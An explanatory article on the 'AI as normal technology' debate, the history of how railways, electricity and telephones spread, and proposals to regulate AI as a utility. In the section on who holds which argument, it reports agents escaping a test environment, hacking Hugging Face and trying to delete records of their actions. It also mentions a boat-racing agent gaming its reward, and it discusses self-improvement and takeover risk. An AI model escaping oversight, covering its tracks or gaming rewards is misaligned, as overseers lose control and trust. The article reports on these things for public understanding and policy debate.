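# AI as just another technology: why many researchers and much of the public doubt that AGI is near or dangerous

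## What the "just another technology" view claims

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work people do with their minds, such as translating a letter, reading an X-ray or writing a program. Many computer scientists, economists and members of the public regard it as one more powerful technology, like the railway, the telephone and electricity. They expect people to adopt AI at their own pace, write laws for it and stay in charge of it, as they did with earlier inventions.

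The view took its current name from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. "Normal" is slightly misleading, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They use the word to reject the picture of AI as something like a new species that acts on its own and may come to outthink people. They also mean it as a description of present AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it, so a reader can accept the description and still doubt the prediction.

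### The terms of the dispute

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is an AI system trained to predict text. Given the words "the capital of France is", it computes which word probably comes next, and it produces whole answers by repeating that step. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and perhaps the best-known critic of the approach, called language models "autocomplete on steroids" in an interview for GZERO Media's *Getting to know generative AI with Gary Marcus*. Developers have since added a lot to this basic design.

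They have built AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using software tools. A coding agent, for example, reads a program, changes it, runs the tests and tries again if they fail.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks for comparing AI systems. One benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, places a system in unfamiliar environments and measures how well it works out what to do. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on it in September 2026, and 99% with extra software around the model. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but denied that it proved AGI, despite the test's name.

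Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across the full range of mental work. A single system would qualify if it could prepare a company's accounts, argue a court case and then learn an unfamiliar profession as well as a capable person. Definitions differ, so two people can agree about what a system does and disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), keep to an older definition, which requires flexible competence in new situations as well as familiar ones. They object to later definitions that equate AGI with high benchmark scores or with the ability to do a large share of economically useful work.

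Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Chess programs already have that kind of lead in chess, and a superintelligence would also have it in physics, business strategy and medicine. The mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965, in a passage that *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes at length. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

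The modern name for Good's mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. A model that designed and trained its own successor, which then did the same, would be an example. Using AI as a laboratory assistant falls well short of it. Anthropic announced in May 2026 that its Claude models had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan warned against reading too much into such evidence. He wrote that handing tasks to AI differs from automating a whole process, and that automating a process need not bring faster progress, let alone recursive self-improvement.

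### Three separable arguments

People who call AI a normal technology rely on up to three claims. In public debate, people tend to treat these claims as one, which makes it hard to tell which of them new evidence counts against.

The **capability argument** is the claim that current methods will not produce AGI soon, or at all. Marcus is its most prominent advocate. He told Hoffmann, in *'Not on the Best Path'*, that large language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns". Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports his remarks at a December 2025 conference, where he said that they lack world models, internal representations of how things in the world behave and affect one another. He did not call AGI impossible, and he thought that some other kind of system might deliver the revolution that language models had not.

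The argument rests on the idea that good performance does not prove abstract reasoning. Quattrociocchi and two colleagues cite a 1964 experiment in which researchers trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort pictures they had never seen, but this did not show that they could reason abstractly. Quattrociocchi and colleagues see a similar gap in language models. When people and models rated the reliability of news outlets under identical conditions, their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the models gave confident verdicts and the people did not.

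This is good evidence that the models reach their answers differently from people, but weaker evidence that they cannot do the work. A system that reasons very differently could still match people at most jobs if its errors were rare enough. An argument about current methods also becomes less relevant as those methods change. By September 2026 Marcus was pointing out, with some satisfaction, that GPT-6 Astra did build symbolic world models. He regarded how robust that ability was as the key open question.

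The **diffusion argument** is the claim that AI will change the economy over decades, however fast its abilities grow. Diffusion is the process by which people and organisations take up a technology and reorganise around it. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, divides the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. First, researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Second, companies turn it into a product, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. Third, early users make simple apps for themselves with the product. Fourth, habits and institutions adapt, as with software extremely tailored to each user's needs. Different things limit the speed of each stage, and a better model removes only some of those limits.

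*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) illustrates the gap between a technology's release and its use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. Institutions can be even slower to change. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the problems the delay causes.

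Many admirers of "AI as Normal Technology" miss that its argument does not depend on AI's abilities reaching a limit. Interest in the essay surged in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, which Narayanan and Kapoor found strange because they had never predicted that AI would stop improving. By the same reasoning, they wrote, a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more doubtful of their view. Their position is consistent, but it means that only evidence about use, jobs and output, not benchmark results, can confirm or refute the diffusion argument.

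The **control argument** is the claim that people can keep AI under control by ordinary engineering, law and organisation. AI researchers distinguish control, which means limiting what a system can reach and checking what it does, from alignment, which means giving it goals that match what people want. A controlled system may still have the wrong goals, so it needs more watching than an aligned one. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that control without alignment is possible, does not seem especially hard and requires no scientific breakthrough.

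Milton Mueller, who studies technology policy at Georgia Tech, makes a legal argument for this view. According to Neuroscience News' *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat*, he sees AI as a collection of applications, many of which are already regulated. Drug authorities can oversee medical AI, for example, and copyright law covers the copying of training data. He also discusses an AI system that was supposed to win a boat-racing video game but instead circled the course because circling earned more points. Mueller attributes this to a badly designed reward, which programmers can fix. The example gives his argument only limited support, because this fault was easy to see, and faults that nobody notices in time are harder to correct.

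Recursive self-improvement is the strongest challenge to the control argument. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the software, where a better design cannot remove them. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. In his September 2026 note, Narayanan says he expects that even when AI can do every well-defined task, people will still have to do the loosely defined work in between. He welcomes this bottleneck because it gives people points at which to oversee the process. A fully closed loop of self-improvement could remove those points, and he thinks regulating such a loop would be better than limiting computing power.

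### Who holds which argument

Marcus accepts the capability argument but has little faith in control as companies now practise it. In the summer of 2026, news broke that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had got out of a test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company's platform. Some tried to delete the records of what they had done. Marcus told Brangham and Norris, in *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, that the episode was alarming, even though he said of such agents that "they're fundamentally not actually that smart". He thinks their lack of intelligence is part of the danger, because an operator cannot tell an agent not to steal credentials and rely on it to understand. He asked for compulsory safety standards and for criminal liability when companies ignore them. Those are ordinary legal tools, so he disagrees with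 the control argument partly over whether anyone is using them. But he had also told the Axios audience that alignment needs a much stronger solution than developers have.

Narayanan and Kapoor take nearly the opposite position. They base their case on diffusion and control, and they describe a world with AI far more advanced than that of 2025. They add that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. For example, a bank executive might expect AI to take twenty years to change banking and still fear what a single escaped system could do next month.

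Mueller, who calls AGI an unscientific myth, accepts both the capability and the control arguments. In *Where I stand on RSI*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) agrees that thousands of agents now work fairly productively inside OpenAI and Anthropic, but says that the step from there to human extinction "feels very religious".

### Present harms and the charge of uselessness

A related claim is that AI's current harms deserve the attention that AGI receives. Mueller argues that the AGI myth distracts policymakers from real problems and encourages sweeping, possibly authoritarian, controls on information technology. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, blames the vocabulary, arguing that talk of superintelligent entities misdirects public concern. Marcus (2026), in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, lists harms including fake pornography of real people, phishing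 scams, disinformation, surveillance and a wave of computer break-ins. He notes that the damage to employment has so far been smaller than some people expected.

People who see AI as a normal technology don't necessarily want to leave it alone. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence, but a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that their argument does not apply to laws on deepfakes, lost jobs or environmental damage. The claim about attention also depends on how large the risk of losing control of AI is. If the risk is tiny, worrying about it wastes effort, but if it is substantial, the existence of deepfakes does nothing to reduce it. The Hugging Face break-in is both a harm that has already happened and a small instance of what people worried about AGI had warned of.

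The view also doesn't imply that AI is useless. Narayanan and Kapoor deny being AI sceptics, and say they could be mistaken for sceptics only inside Silicon Valley. They expect AI to have profound effects, including effects on work that are large by the standards of economists in the field. Normal technologies can also do a lot of damage as they spread. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, mentions the railway and oil monopolies, and the dangerous mines and meatpacking plants that came before safety laws.

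Some critics do think that AI fails to work as its sellers promise, and they tend to dislike the word "normal". Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's previous book was titled *AI Snake Oil* and asks what has changed since. Watters rejects predictions of doom as firmly as they do, but objects that calling AI normal makes its spread look like inevitable progress, when people could still refuse it.

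### The opposing view

Those who expect AGI soon point out that AI already does much of the work of building AI. Once it equals the best human researchers, they argue, each generation of systems will speed up the creation of the next, without slow human steps in between. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to reach that level within a couple of years and to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030. A system far more capable than its overseers might pursue aims they never intended, and they might be unable to stop it. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Some who expect slower progress also take the danger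 seriously. Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, gives a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and agreed in Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that society needs a plan. Supporters of this view can also point to the sceptics' own tests. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, remembers computer scientists saying twenty years ago that it would be time to panic when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved famous mathematical problems, both of which have now happened.

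By December 2026, AI had begun to solve the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses 372 results that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced by then. Salvaggio reports that METR, an evaluation organisation, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping with the work. In September, Narayanan quoted an OpenAI statement that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement had not begun.

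## How railways, telephones and electricity spread, 1830s to 1990s

The timescale in the diffusion argument comes from economic history. Railways, telephones and electric power each took decades to spread, and people who call AI a normal technology expect it to do the same. This history cannot settle the arguments about capability or control, because nobody expected a dynamo to match the human mind or feared that it would pursue aims of its own.

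### What railways added by 1890

American companies opened their first steam railways around 1830, and by 1890 the country had more than 160,000 miles of track. Many historians considered railways indispensable to American growth. The economic historian Robert Fogel tested that belief in a 1964 book, part of the work that won him a Nobel Prize in 1993. He asked how much long-haul and short-haul farm freight had depended on railways, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad Redux*.

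Fogel compared what it cost Americans to ship their farm goods by rail in 1890 with a counterfactual, his estimate of what it would have cost to move the same goods between the same places by river, canal and wagon. He allowed for some 5,000 miles of extra canals that people could have dug. He called the difference between the two costs the "social saving". If a ton of wheat cost $5 to ship by rail and $8 by water and wagon, for example, the railway saved $3 on that ton. Fogel regarded the total as an upper limit, because people without railways would have farmed in different places and sent less over the costly routes.

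Fogel put the loss for farm freight at just under 3% of gross national product (GNP), the value of everything the country produced in a year. The American economy grew by nearly 4% a year in the 1890s, so the loss came to less than one year's growth. In Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn’t Change the World?*, a teacher who assigns Fogel's work to business students draws the lesson that people can easily overstate the benefits of new things.

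Other economic historians disagreed, among them Paul David, whose later work on electricity is the main source of the comparison with AI. Another way to measure the effect is through land prices. *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (Donaldson and Hornbeck, 2016) mapped the country's railways and waterways and calculated the cheapest freight routes between counties to measure each county's "market access", roughly how cheaply its farmers could reach buyers elsewhere.

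In a 2013 version of the study, Donaldson and Hornbeck found that a 10% improvement in access went with a rise of about 11% in farmland values. They estimated that removing every railway in 1890 would have cut the total value of American farmland by 64%. Extra canals would have offset only 13% of that loss, and better country roads 20%. This contradicts Fogel less than it seems to, because the annual return on farmland was a small part of national income. In the published article, they put the annual loss at about 3% of GNP, slightly above Fogel's figure.

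In *Railroads, Reallocation, and the Rise of American Manufacturing*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg studied factories and found much larger gains from railways than earlier researchers had. Suppose a county's factories could have earned an extra $100 by spending $80 more on labour and materials, but a constraint such as scarce credit held them back. A railway that led them to expand would then have created $20 of value that doesn't appear in freight bills. Fogel's upper limit leaves out such gains.

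Economists still disagree about how much railways added to the economy, even with more than a century of records. Fogel's estimate was low partly because canals could do much of the same work, so it is a poor guide to any technology without a close substitute.

### From line shafts to separate motors

Writers on AI cite the case of electricity most often. A dynamo turns motion into electric current, and a motor turns the current back into motion. According to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and manufacturers probably first used it to drive machinery a year later.

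Most factories of the time had a single steam engine or water wheel. It turned long iron or steel shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts ran from the shafts down to the machines. All the shafts and belts turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the entire factory. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work required a different order.

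At first, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the same shafts, belts and factory layout. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way. Electricity gave mills cleaner, steadier power and let them draw it from a river some distance away.

In the 1890s some firms divided their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. This "group drive" let a firm switch off one department while the others ran, and it typically saved 20 to 25% of the coal. But energy was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so even a firm at the top of that range cut its total costs by less than 1%.

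The larger gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Managers could now arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes through the space that belts had filled, add a new wing without rehanging the shafts, and put up lighter buildings. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers that output had often risen by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of one locomotive works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power. Crocker's figures come from enthusiasts speaking at engineering meetings, not from controlled comparisons, so they may well be too high. Still, they show that people knew what unit drive could do about twenty years before most factories had it.

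The delay had several causes. Toolmakers had to redesign belt-driven machines around motors. In 1909, factories still generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, and cheap power from large central stations arrived only in the following decade. Above all, few owners would scrap a steam plant that still worked. One Maine shoe factory kept its line shafts until 1962.

David (1990), in *The Dynamo & the Computer*, adds that firms needed architects and engineers who could design an electric factory, and that these people learned the job one building at a time. Fast-growing industries such as tobacco and transport equipment got the best new factories first. Elsewhere, owners who added motors to the old shafting had two sets of equipment, which made their capital look less productive than before.

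The gains finally appeared in the national figures after the First World War. Growth in total factor productivity is the output growth that more labour or capital does not explain. David and Wright (2003) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups.

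David found that the spread of electric motors accounted statistically for only about half of the acceleration in productivity growth. Mass immigration from Europe had also ended, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. David and Wright think this pushed employers to hire more carefully and keep their workers longer, just as the new factories were making steady workers more valuable.

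### The diffusion curve

The share of factory power from electric motors rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The middle column below comes from the horsepower figures Devine compiled in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, and the right-hand column comes from a simple formula.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Share from the formula |
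|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 1899 | 5% | 5% |
| 1909 | 25% | 21% |
| 1919 | 53% | 54% |
| 1929 | 78% | 84% |
| 1939 | 86% | 96% |

Economists call this S-shaped path a logistic curve and write it as

F(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here F(t) is the share of eventual users who have adopted the technology by year t, m is the year the share reaches half, k sets the speed of adoption, and e is about 2.718. The share grows each year by roughly k × F × (1 − F). Growth is slow at the start because few people have the technology and can show it to others, and slow at the end because few people remain without it.

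The right-hand column uses k = 0.15 and m = 1918. For 1929, k(t − m) is 0.15 × 11 = 1.65. Since e^(−1.65) is about 0.19, F is 1 divided by 1.19, or 84%. The time from 10% to 90% is always about 4.4 divided by k, which is 29 years here. Ausubel and Marchetti (1997), in *Elektron*, fitted a curve of the same type to Devine's data and estimated that the whole change took about fifty years.

The formula fits past data much better than it predicts the future. A forecaster in 1899 would have had only the figures for 1889 and 1899. The curve through those two points reaches half of factory power by 1909 and 95% by 1919, but the true figure for 1919 was 53%. Anyone who fits such a curve to the first few years of AI use could be as far off, in either direction.

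The table also measures motor capacity rather than the number of machines driven. Unit drive often needed five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive, because each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load. So the figures for 1929 and 1939 probably overstate how complete the change was.

### The telephone in American homes

The telephone took even longer to spread. Alexander Graham Bell patented it in 1876, but only 35% of American households had one in 1920, according to the US Census Bureau's *Selected Communications Media* (2003). The share passed half in 1946, seventy years after the patent, and reached 80% in 1962 and 90% in 1970.

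Telephones spread slowly partly because companies had to run a wire to every home, according to Transport Geography's *US Household Penetration of Telecommunications, 1920-2025*. Television sets needed no such wire, and the share of homes with one rose from 9% in 1950 to 87% in 1960. Electric light also required wiring. David puts the share of American homes with electric light at 3% in 1899. About 1940 the share was nearly 80%, but nearly two-thirds of farm homes were still without it, according to IEEE REACH (2018).

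Adoption can also reverse. The share of households with a telephone fell from 42% in 1929 to 31% in 1933, during the Depression. On farms the decline began earlier and lasted longer. In 1920, 39% of American farms had a telephone, and by 1940 25% did, according to USDA's *Telephone-Farms Reporting, by Divisions and States*. *Technology's Retreat* (1987) reports that at least a third of the farm homes that once had a telephone gave it up.

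Poverty alone doesn't explain why some households gave up their telephones, because radio ownership rose from 39% of households in 1930 to 73% in 1940. A family bought a radio once but had to pay for a telephone every month. A smooth S-curve doesn't account for people who try a technology and decide it isn't worth the money.

### Computers and Solow's paradox

By the 1980s American companies had spent heavily on computers, yet productivity growth had slowed. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that people could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The remark became known as Solow's paradox.

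David answered this complaint with the history of factory electrification. He argued that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos, because electric motors then supplied only about 5% of factory power and the surge of the 1920s was two decades away. Computers were at a similar stage in 1990. They provided less than 2% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979 and about 14% by 1990, according to figures cited by David and Wright. American productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s, which gave David's answer some support, but the faster growth lasted only about a decade.

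Economists class both inventions as general-purpose technologies, a term Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced in the 1990s. Such a technology is useful in most parts of the economy, keeps improving, and makes inventing more rewarding for its users. The two economists called these technologies "enabling" because they open up opportunities but leave other people to work out how to use them. Cheap electric power rewarded engineers who designed better factories, and better microchips reward companies that design products around them. Progress can stall because users wait for the technology to improve while its makers wait for customers.

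Other economists have extended the label "general-purpose technology" to lasers, the waterwheel and the factory system, and David and Wright worry that the concept "may be getting out of hand". Applying the label to AI gives a reason to expect wide effects and some delay, but no estimate of how long the delay will be.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained the delay with the productivity J-curve, named for the way measured productivity dips and then climbs. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100 of goods an hour, and it moves ten of them to redesigning the business around a new technology. Sales fall by 10%, and so does measured productivity, because statisticians don't count the redesign as output even though it is valuable to the firm. Once the redesign is in place, the 100 workers might each produce $115 of goods an hour. Statisticians then record a leap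 in productivity, part of which is the return on the earlier, uncounted investment.

The idea explains how an important technology can look useless for years. Readers of *AI Snake Oil* might point out that a truly useless technology would look the same, so poor statistics cannot show which kind it is. David and Wright think history can justify patience with computers, but not predicting that a surge must come, let alone when.

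Bad measurement also explains some of the paradox. Customers were better off when airlines began to answer reservation calls around the clock, but output statistics did not capture the benefit. David and Wright also blame the way firms used personal computers. In the mid-1980s, personal computers quickly replaced dedicated word processors, and people used them to produce better-looking documents and more reports, but the organisation of the work changed little.

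### Which delays software would escape

Narayanan, in slides based on his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses the electrified factory as an example of a technology that required firms to reorganise. The comparison with AI holds only to the extent that the causes of delay are the same, and some of the earlier causes were physical. Power companies had to build generating stations and string wires, and manufacturers had to wait for new buildings and machine tools. Telephone companies had to connect each farmhouse. Office workers can use AI through the computers and internet connections they already have. AI companies still have to build data centres, but one data centre can serve customers in many countries, and the companies can give every customer an improved model on the same day.

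Old systems would slow the adoption of software, as old equipment slowed electrification, and in one respect they may slow it more. When a steam engine wore out, its owner had a reason to rethink the factory, but a company's records, programs and procedures do not wear out in that way. David gave this as a reason to expect firms to reorganise their use of information slowly. He also thought fitting computers to people was harder than installing electric light and power. Ausubel and Marchetti considered the resistance to electric factories more mental than economic or technical. If they were right, avoiding the need for new wires and buildings would remove only part of the delay.

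Personal computers are a closer precedent for AI than dynamos. Firms bought them quickly, with little new building, but as with dynamos, took years to change how they worked. So even very rapid adoption of AI would not by itself refute the diffusion argument, which is about how people use the technology once they have it.

Electrification abroad gives more support to those who expect faster change. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. By 1930 Japan had switched to electric power more completely than America had, although it relied entirely on borrowed technology. David and Wright conclude that a country can adopt a technology quickly when others have already made the mistakes. Much of the American delay was therefore time spent learning, and knowledge of how to use AI may spread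 faster than knowledge of how to lay out a factory. A firm that works out how to handle insurance claims with AI agents can copy the arrangement to all its branches at once.

AI may also be able to do some of the reorganising that its adoption requires. Electric motors could not, so every factory owner needed one of the few engineers who could design a factory to make the best use of them. An AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records, and a more capable one might also redesign the company's procedures. Managers would still have to accept the new design, and in a bank or a hospital, so would the regulator.

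## The utility argument, from the computer utility of 1961 to AI in 2026

When central power stations began to offer cheap electricity in the 1910s, most American factories gave up their own generators and bought from a utility. A utility is a company that sells a basic service to everyone over a shared network, usually under public rules on access and price. Many people expect AI to become a utility too, but they mean two different things by that.

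Some people who call AI a utility predict that it will become a standard service sold by the meter. This fits the diffusion argument, because firms that buy an ordinary input still have to learn how to use it. Others propose that the law should give AI companies the duties governments placed on railways and telephone companies, which is a version of the control argument. An AI executive can hope for metered sales and still fear price regulation.

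### Computing by the meter

In a 1961 lecture for MIT's centenary, John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" a few years earlier, suggested that a public utility might one day sell computing, much as the telephone company sold calls. His subject was time-sharing, in which one large computer switches between many people's jobs so fast that each person seems to have the machine to themselves. According to *Fifty years of seconds* (2011), a blogger's account of the published lectures, nobody had mentioned time-sharing in public before.

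MIT was already planning such a system. *Toward the Computer Utility*, a memoir by a computer scientist who took part, describes the study group that McCarthy led in 1960 and Project MAC, the research programme that grew out of it. Robert Fano, who ran the project, wanted the computer utility to store a community's knowledge and let people share data and procedures, as well as provide cheap arithmetic.

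Martin Greenberger, who edited the lectures, asked in *The Computers of Tomorrow* (1964) why computing had not spread through industry as electricity had. Three cents could keep a large light bulb burning all night or buy about 30,000 additions on a big computer, enough to balance many bank statements. The computing price excluded communication and programming, but it was falling, while electricity rates had hardly changed in twenty years. The difficulty was selling small amounts of computing regularly to many customers.

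Time-sharing was supposed to solve that problem. In 1966 the Canadian technologist Douglas Parkhill published a book about it, *The Challenge of the Computer Utility*. According to History of Information's *Douglas Parkhill Issues a Predictive Discussion of the Features of Cloud Computing*, he foresaw features of cloud computing that became common only in this century. According to History of Computer Communications, IBM expected time-sharing to take 30% of the computer market, and General Electric expected three-quarters of all computers to support it by 1970. *Business Week* forecast time-sharing sales of $2.5 billion within five years, up from $20 million in 1968.

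Instead, computers became cheap enough to own. Companies bought minicomputers in the 1970s and personal computers in the 1980s, and the idea of a computer utility faded. Electricity stayed a utility because a generator in the basement never became cheaper than the grid. So a technology can look like a natural utility while its equipment is expensive and stop looking like one when prices fall. The same could happen to AI if good models run on customers' own machines.

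The business writer Nicholas Carr revived the comparison in a different form in *IT doesn't matter, part 1*, the opening of an article for the *Harvard Business Review* (Carr, 2003). He grouped information technology with railways and electric power as "infrastructural technologies". While companies are still building such a technology into commerce, a firm that sees its uses early can gain a strong advantage. As the technology becomes cheap and common, every rival can buy it, so it gives none of them an edge. A manufacturer who electrified in 1905 could undersell a competitor with line shafts, but by 1940 nobody won customers by having electricity. In *The End of Corporate Computing*, a later article for *MIT Sloan Management Review*, Carr predicted that companies would stop owning computers and buy computing from central suppliers, as they had come to buy power.

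*Much ado about IT*, a reply to Carr, objected that information technology differs from railways and electricity because it keeps changing and people can use it for far more things. Both sides turned out to be partly right. Amazon began renting out storage and computing power in 2006, and this "cloud computing" became roughly the metered service that McCarthy had described 45 years earlier. But other retailers did not become Amazon's equals by renting the same servers, because what companies do with computers varies much more than what they do with electricity.

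AI companies now use the comparison to describe their own plans. At an infrastructure summit held by the investment firm BlackRock in March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that people would buy intelligence from his company on a meter, as they buy electricity or water, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*. Tom's Guide's *'People will buy intelligence from us on a meter'* reports that critics worried about who would control such a service.

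Companies that build products on a language model already pay by the token, a piece of text that averages somewhat less than a word. In August 2025 OpenAI charged $1.25 for every million tokens that its GPT-5 model read. At that rate, Greenberger's three cents would have paid for 24,000 tokens, the length of a long magazine article or two. But tokens from different sellers are not interchangeable the way kilowatt-hours are, because a better model gives a better answer for the same amount of text. Altman's forecast is therefore sound as a description of how people will pay for AI, but weaker as a forecast that AI will become a standard good.

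### The duties of railways and telephone companies

Calling AI a utility in the legal sense means bringing it under rules that American lawmakers wrote mainly for railways and telephones. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) propose using many of these rules. They divide the AI industry into four layers: chips, the cloud computing that runs on them, models, and the applications people use. A few firms dominate the lower layers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft lead in cloud computing, and many applications that seem to compete with one another depend on these three companies.

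The usual reason for regulating a utility is natural monopoly, which exists when one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two. Suppose a railway line costs $10 million a year to maintain, however much it carries, and each ton costs another $1 to haul. One company can carry 10 million tons for $20 million. Two companies that each keep a line and split the traffic spend $30 million. With C for total cost and Q₁ and Q₂ for the amounts each firm would supply, the condition is

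C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Competition in such a market wastes money on duplicate track and tends to leave one company, which can then raise prices. Narechania argued in an earlier article that machine learning has this structure, because training a model costs a great deal and each answer costs little.

Common carriage is the duty to serve anyone who asks and pays, on equal terms. English courts had long applied it to ferrymen and innkeepers when Congress extended it to railways in the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, after farmers and small merchants complained of secret discounts for large shippers. The act required railways to publish their prices and charge everyone those prices. Applied to AI, the rule would require a cloud company to offer small developers the same computing power, at the same price, that it offers its own AI division. Narechania and Sitaraman would also consider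 this duty for the makers of chips and models.

They prefer a stricter rule where feasible. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railways from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, so that a railway that owned a coal mine could not squeeze out other mines. A similar "structural separation" would keep cloud companies out of the model and application businesses. Separation is easier to enforce than equal treatment, because a regulator only has to check which businesses a company is in.

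The Hepburn Act also gave a federal commission the power to set maximum railway rates. Regulators of utilities came to do this with a standard calculation:

allowed revenue = running costs + (permitted rate of return × capital invested)

A company with running costs of $60 million, $400 million of capital and a permitted return of 10% may collect $100 million a year. If it sells a billion units, the price is ten cents each. This method protects customers from a monopolist and gives investors a return, but it also rewards a company for investing more than it needs to, which in AI would mean building more data centres.

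The idea of universal service comes from the telephone industry. Theodore Vail, the president of AT&T, adopted the slogan "One system, one policy, universal service" in 1908. He meant that every subscriber should be able to reach every other through a single network, which he wanted to be AT&T's. Lawmakers later used the phrase to mean affordable service in every home, including remote farms that cost more to connect than their owners paid. Telephone companies covered the loss by charging other customers more.

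Regulators also required telephone companies to connect their networks and to let customers keep their numbers when they switched companies. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest an AI equivalent, a common technical interface that would let a developer move an application from OpenAI's model to Google's without rewriting it.

Narechania and Sitaraman's main proposal for access to computing power is a public option, a government service that competes with private ones. Japan was already building a supercomputer for its AI companies, and American legislators had proposed a National AI Research Resource. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that the American program could strengthen the same few cloud companies by buying computing power from them.

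### Bills and proposals of 2025 and 2026

Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) brought the legal idea to a wider audience and compared the large models that other products depend on to electric infrastructure. In June 2026 Bridge Michigan reported that Abdul El-Sayed, then running in Michigan's Democratic primary for the US Senate, had argued at recent forums that the government should regulate AI firms as public utilities and that the country would have to move to public ownership. Abdul for Senate's policy paper *First, Do No Harm* (2026) cites the power of state utility commissions to veto major decisions by electricity companies. A spokesman for Mallory McMorrow, a rival candidate, replied that Michigan's utility regulation was "slow, often unaccountable, and somehow always more expensive."

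Senator Bernie Sanders, who endorsed El-Sayed, proposed partial public ownership instead. According to Fortune (2026), his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, payable in shares. The government would use its votes and board seats to block harmful decisions. Such a plan would change who profits from AI but would not by itself require a company to serve every customer or charge a regulated price. Parts of it appeal even to the industry. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI has called for a public wealth fund that gives every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and Anthropic has backed national funds with stakes in AI.

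Other federal proposals of 2026 were mainly about safety. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, introduced in July, would make developers give the National Security Agency access to their most powerful models at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 a day. The bill would not let the agency forbid a release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). Similar testing under a White House order from June was voluntary. Leading AI companies proposed a self-regulating body like the one for American stockbrokers. Anthropic also proposed testing modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). None of these plans depends on natural monopoly, because safety checks would be useful even in a market with many competitors.

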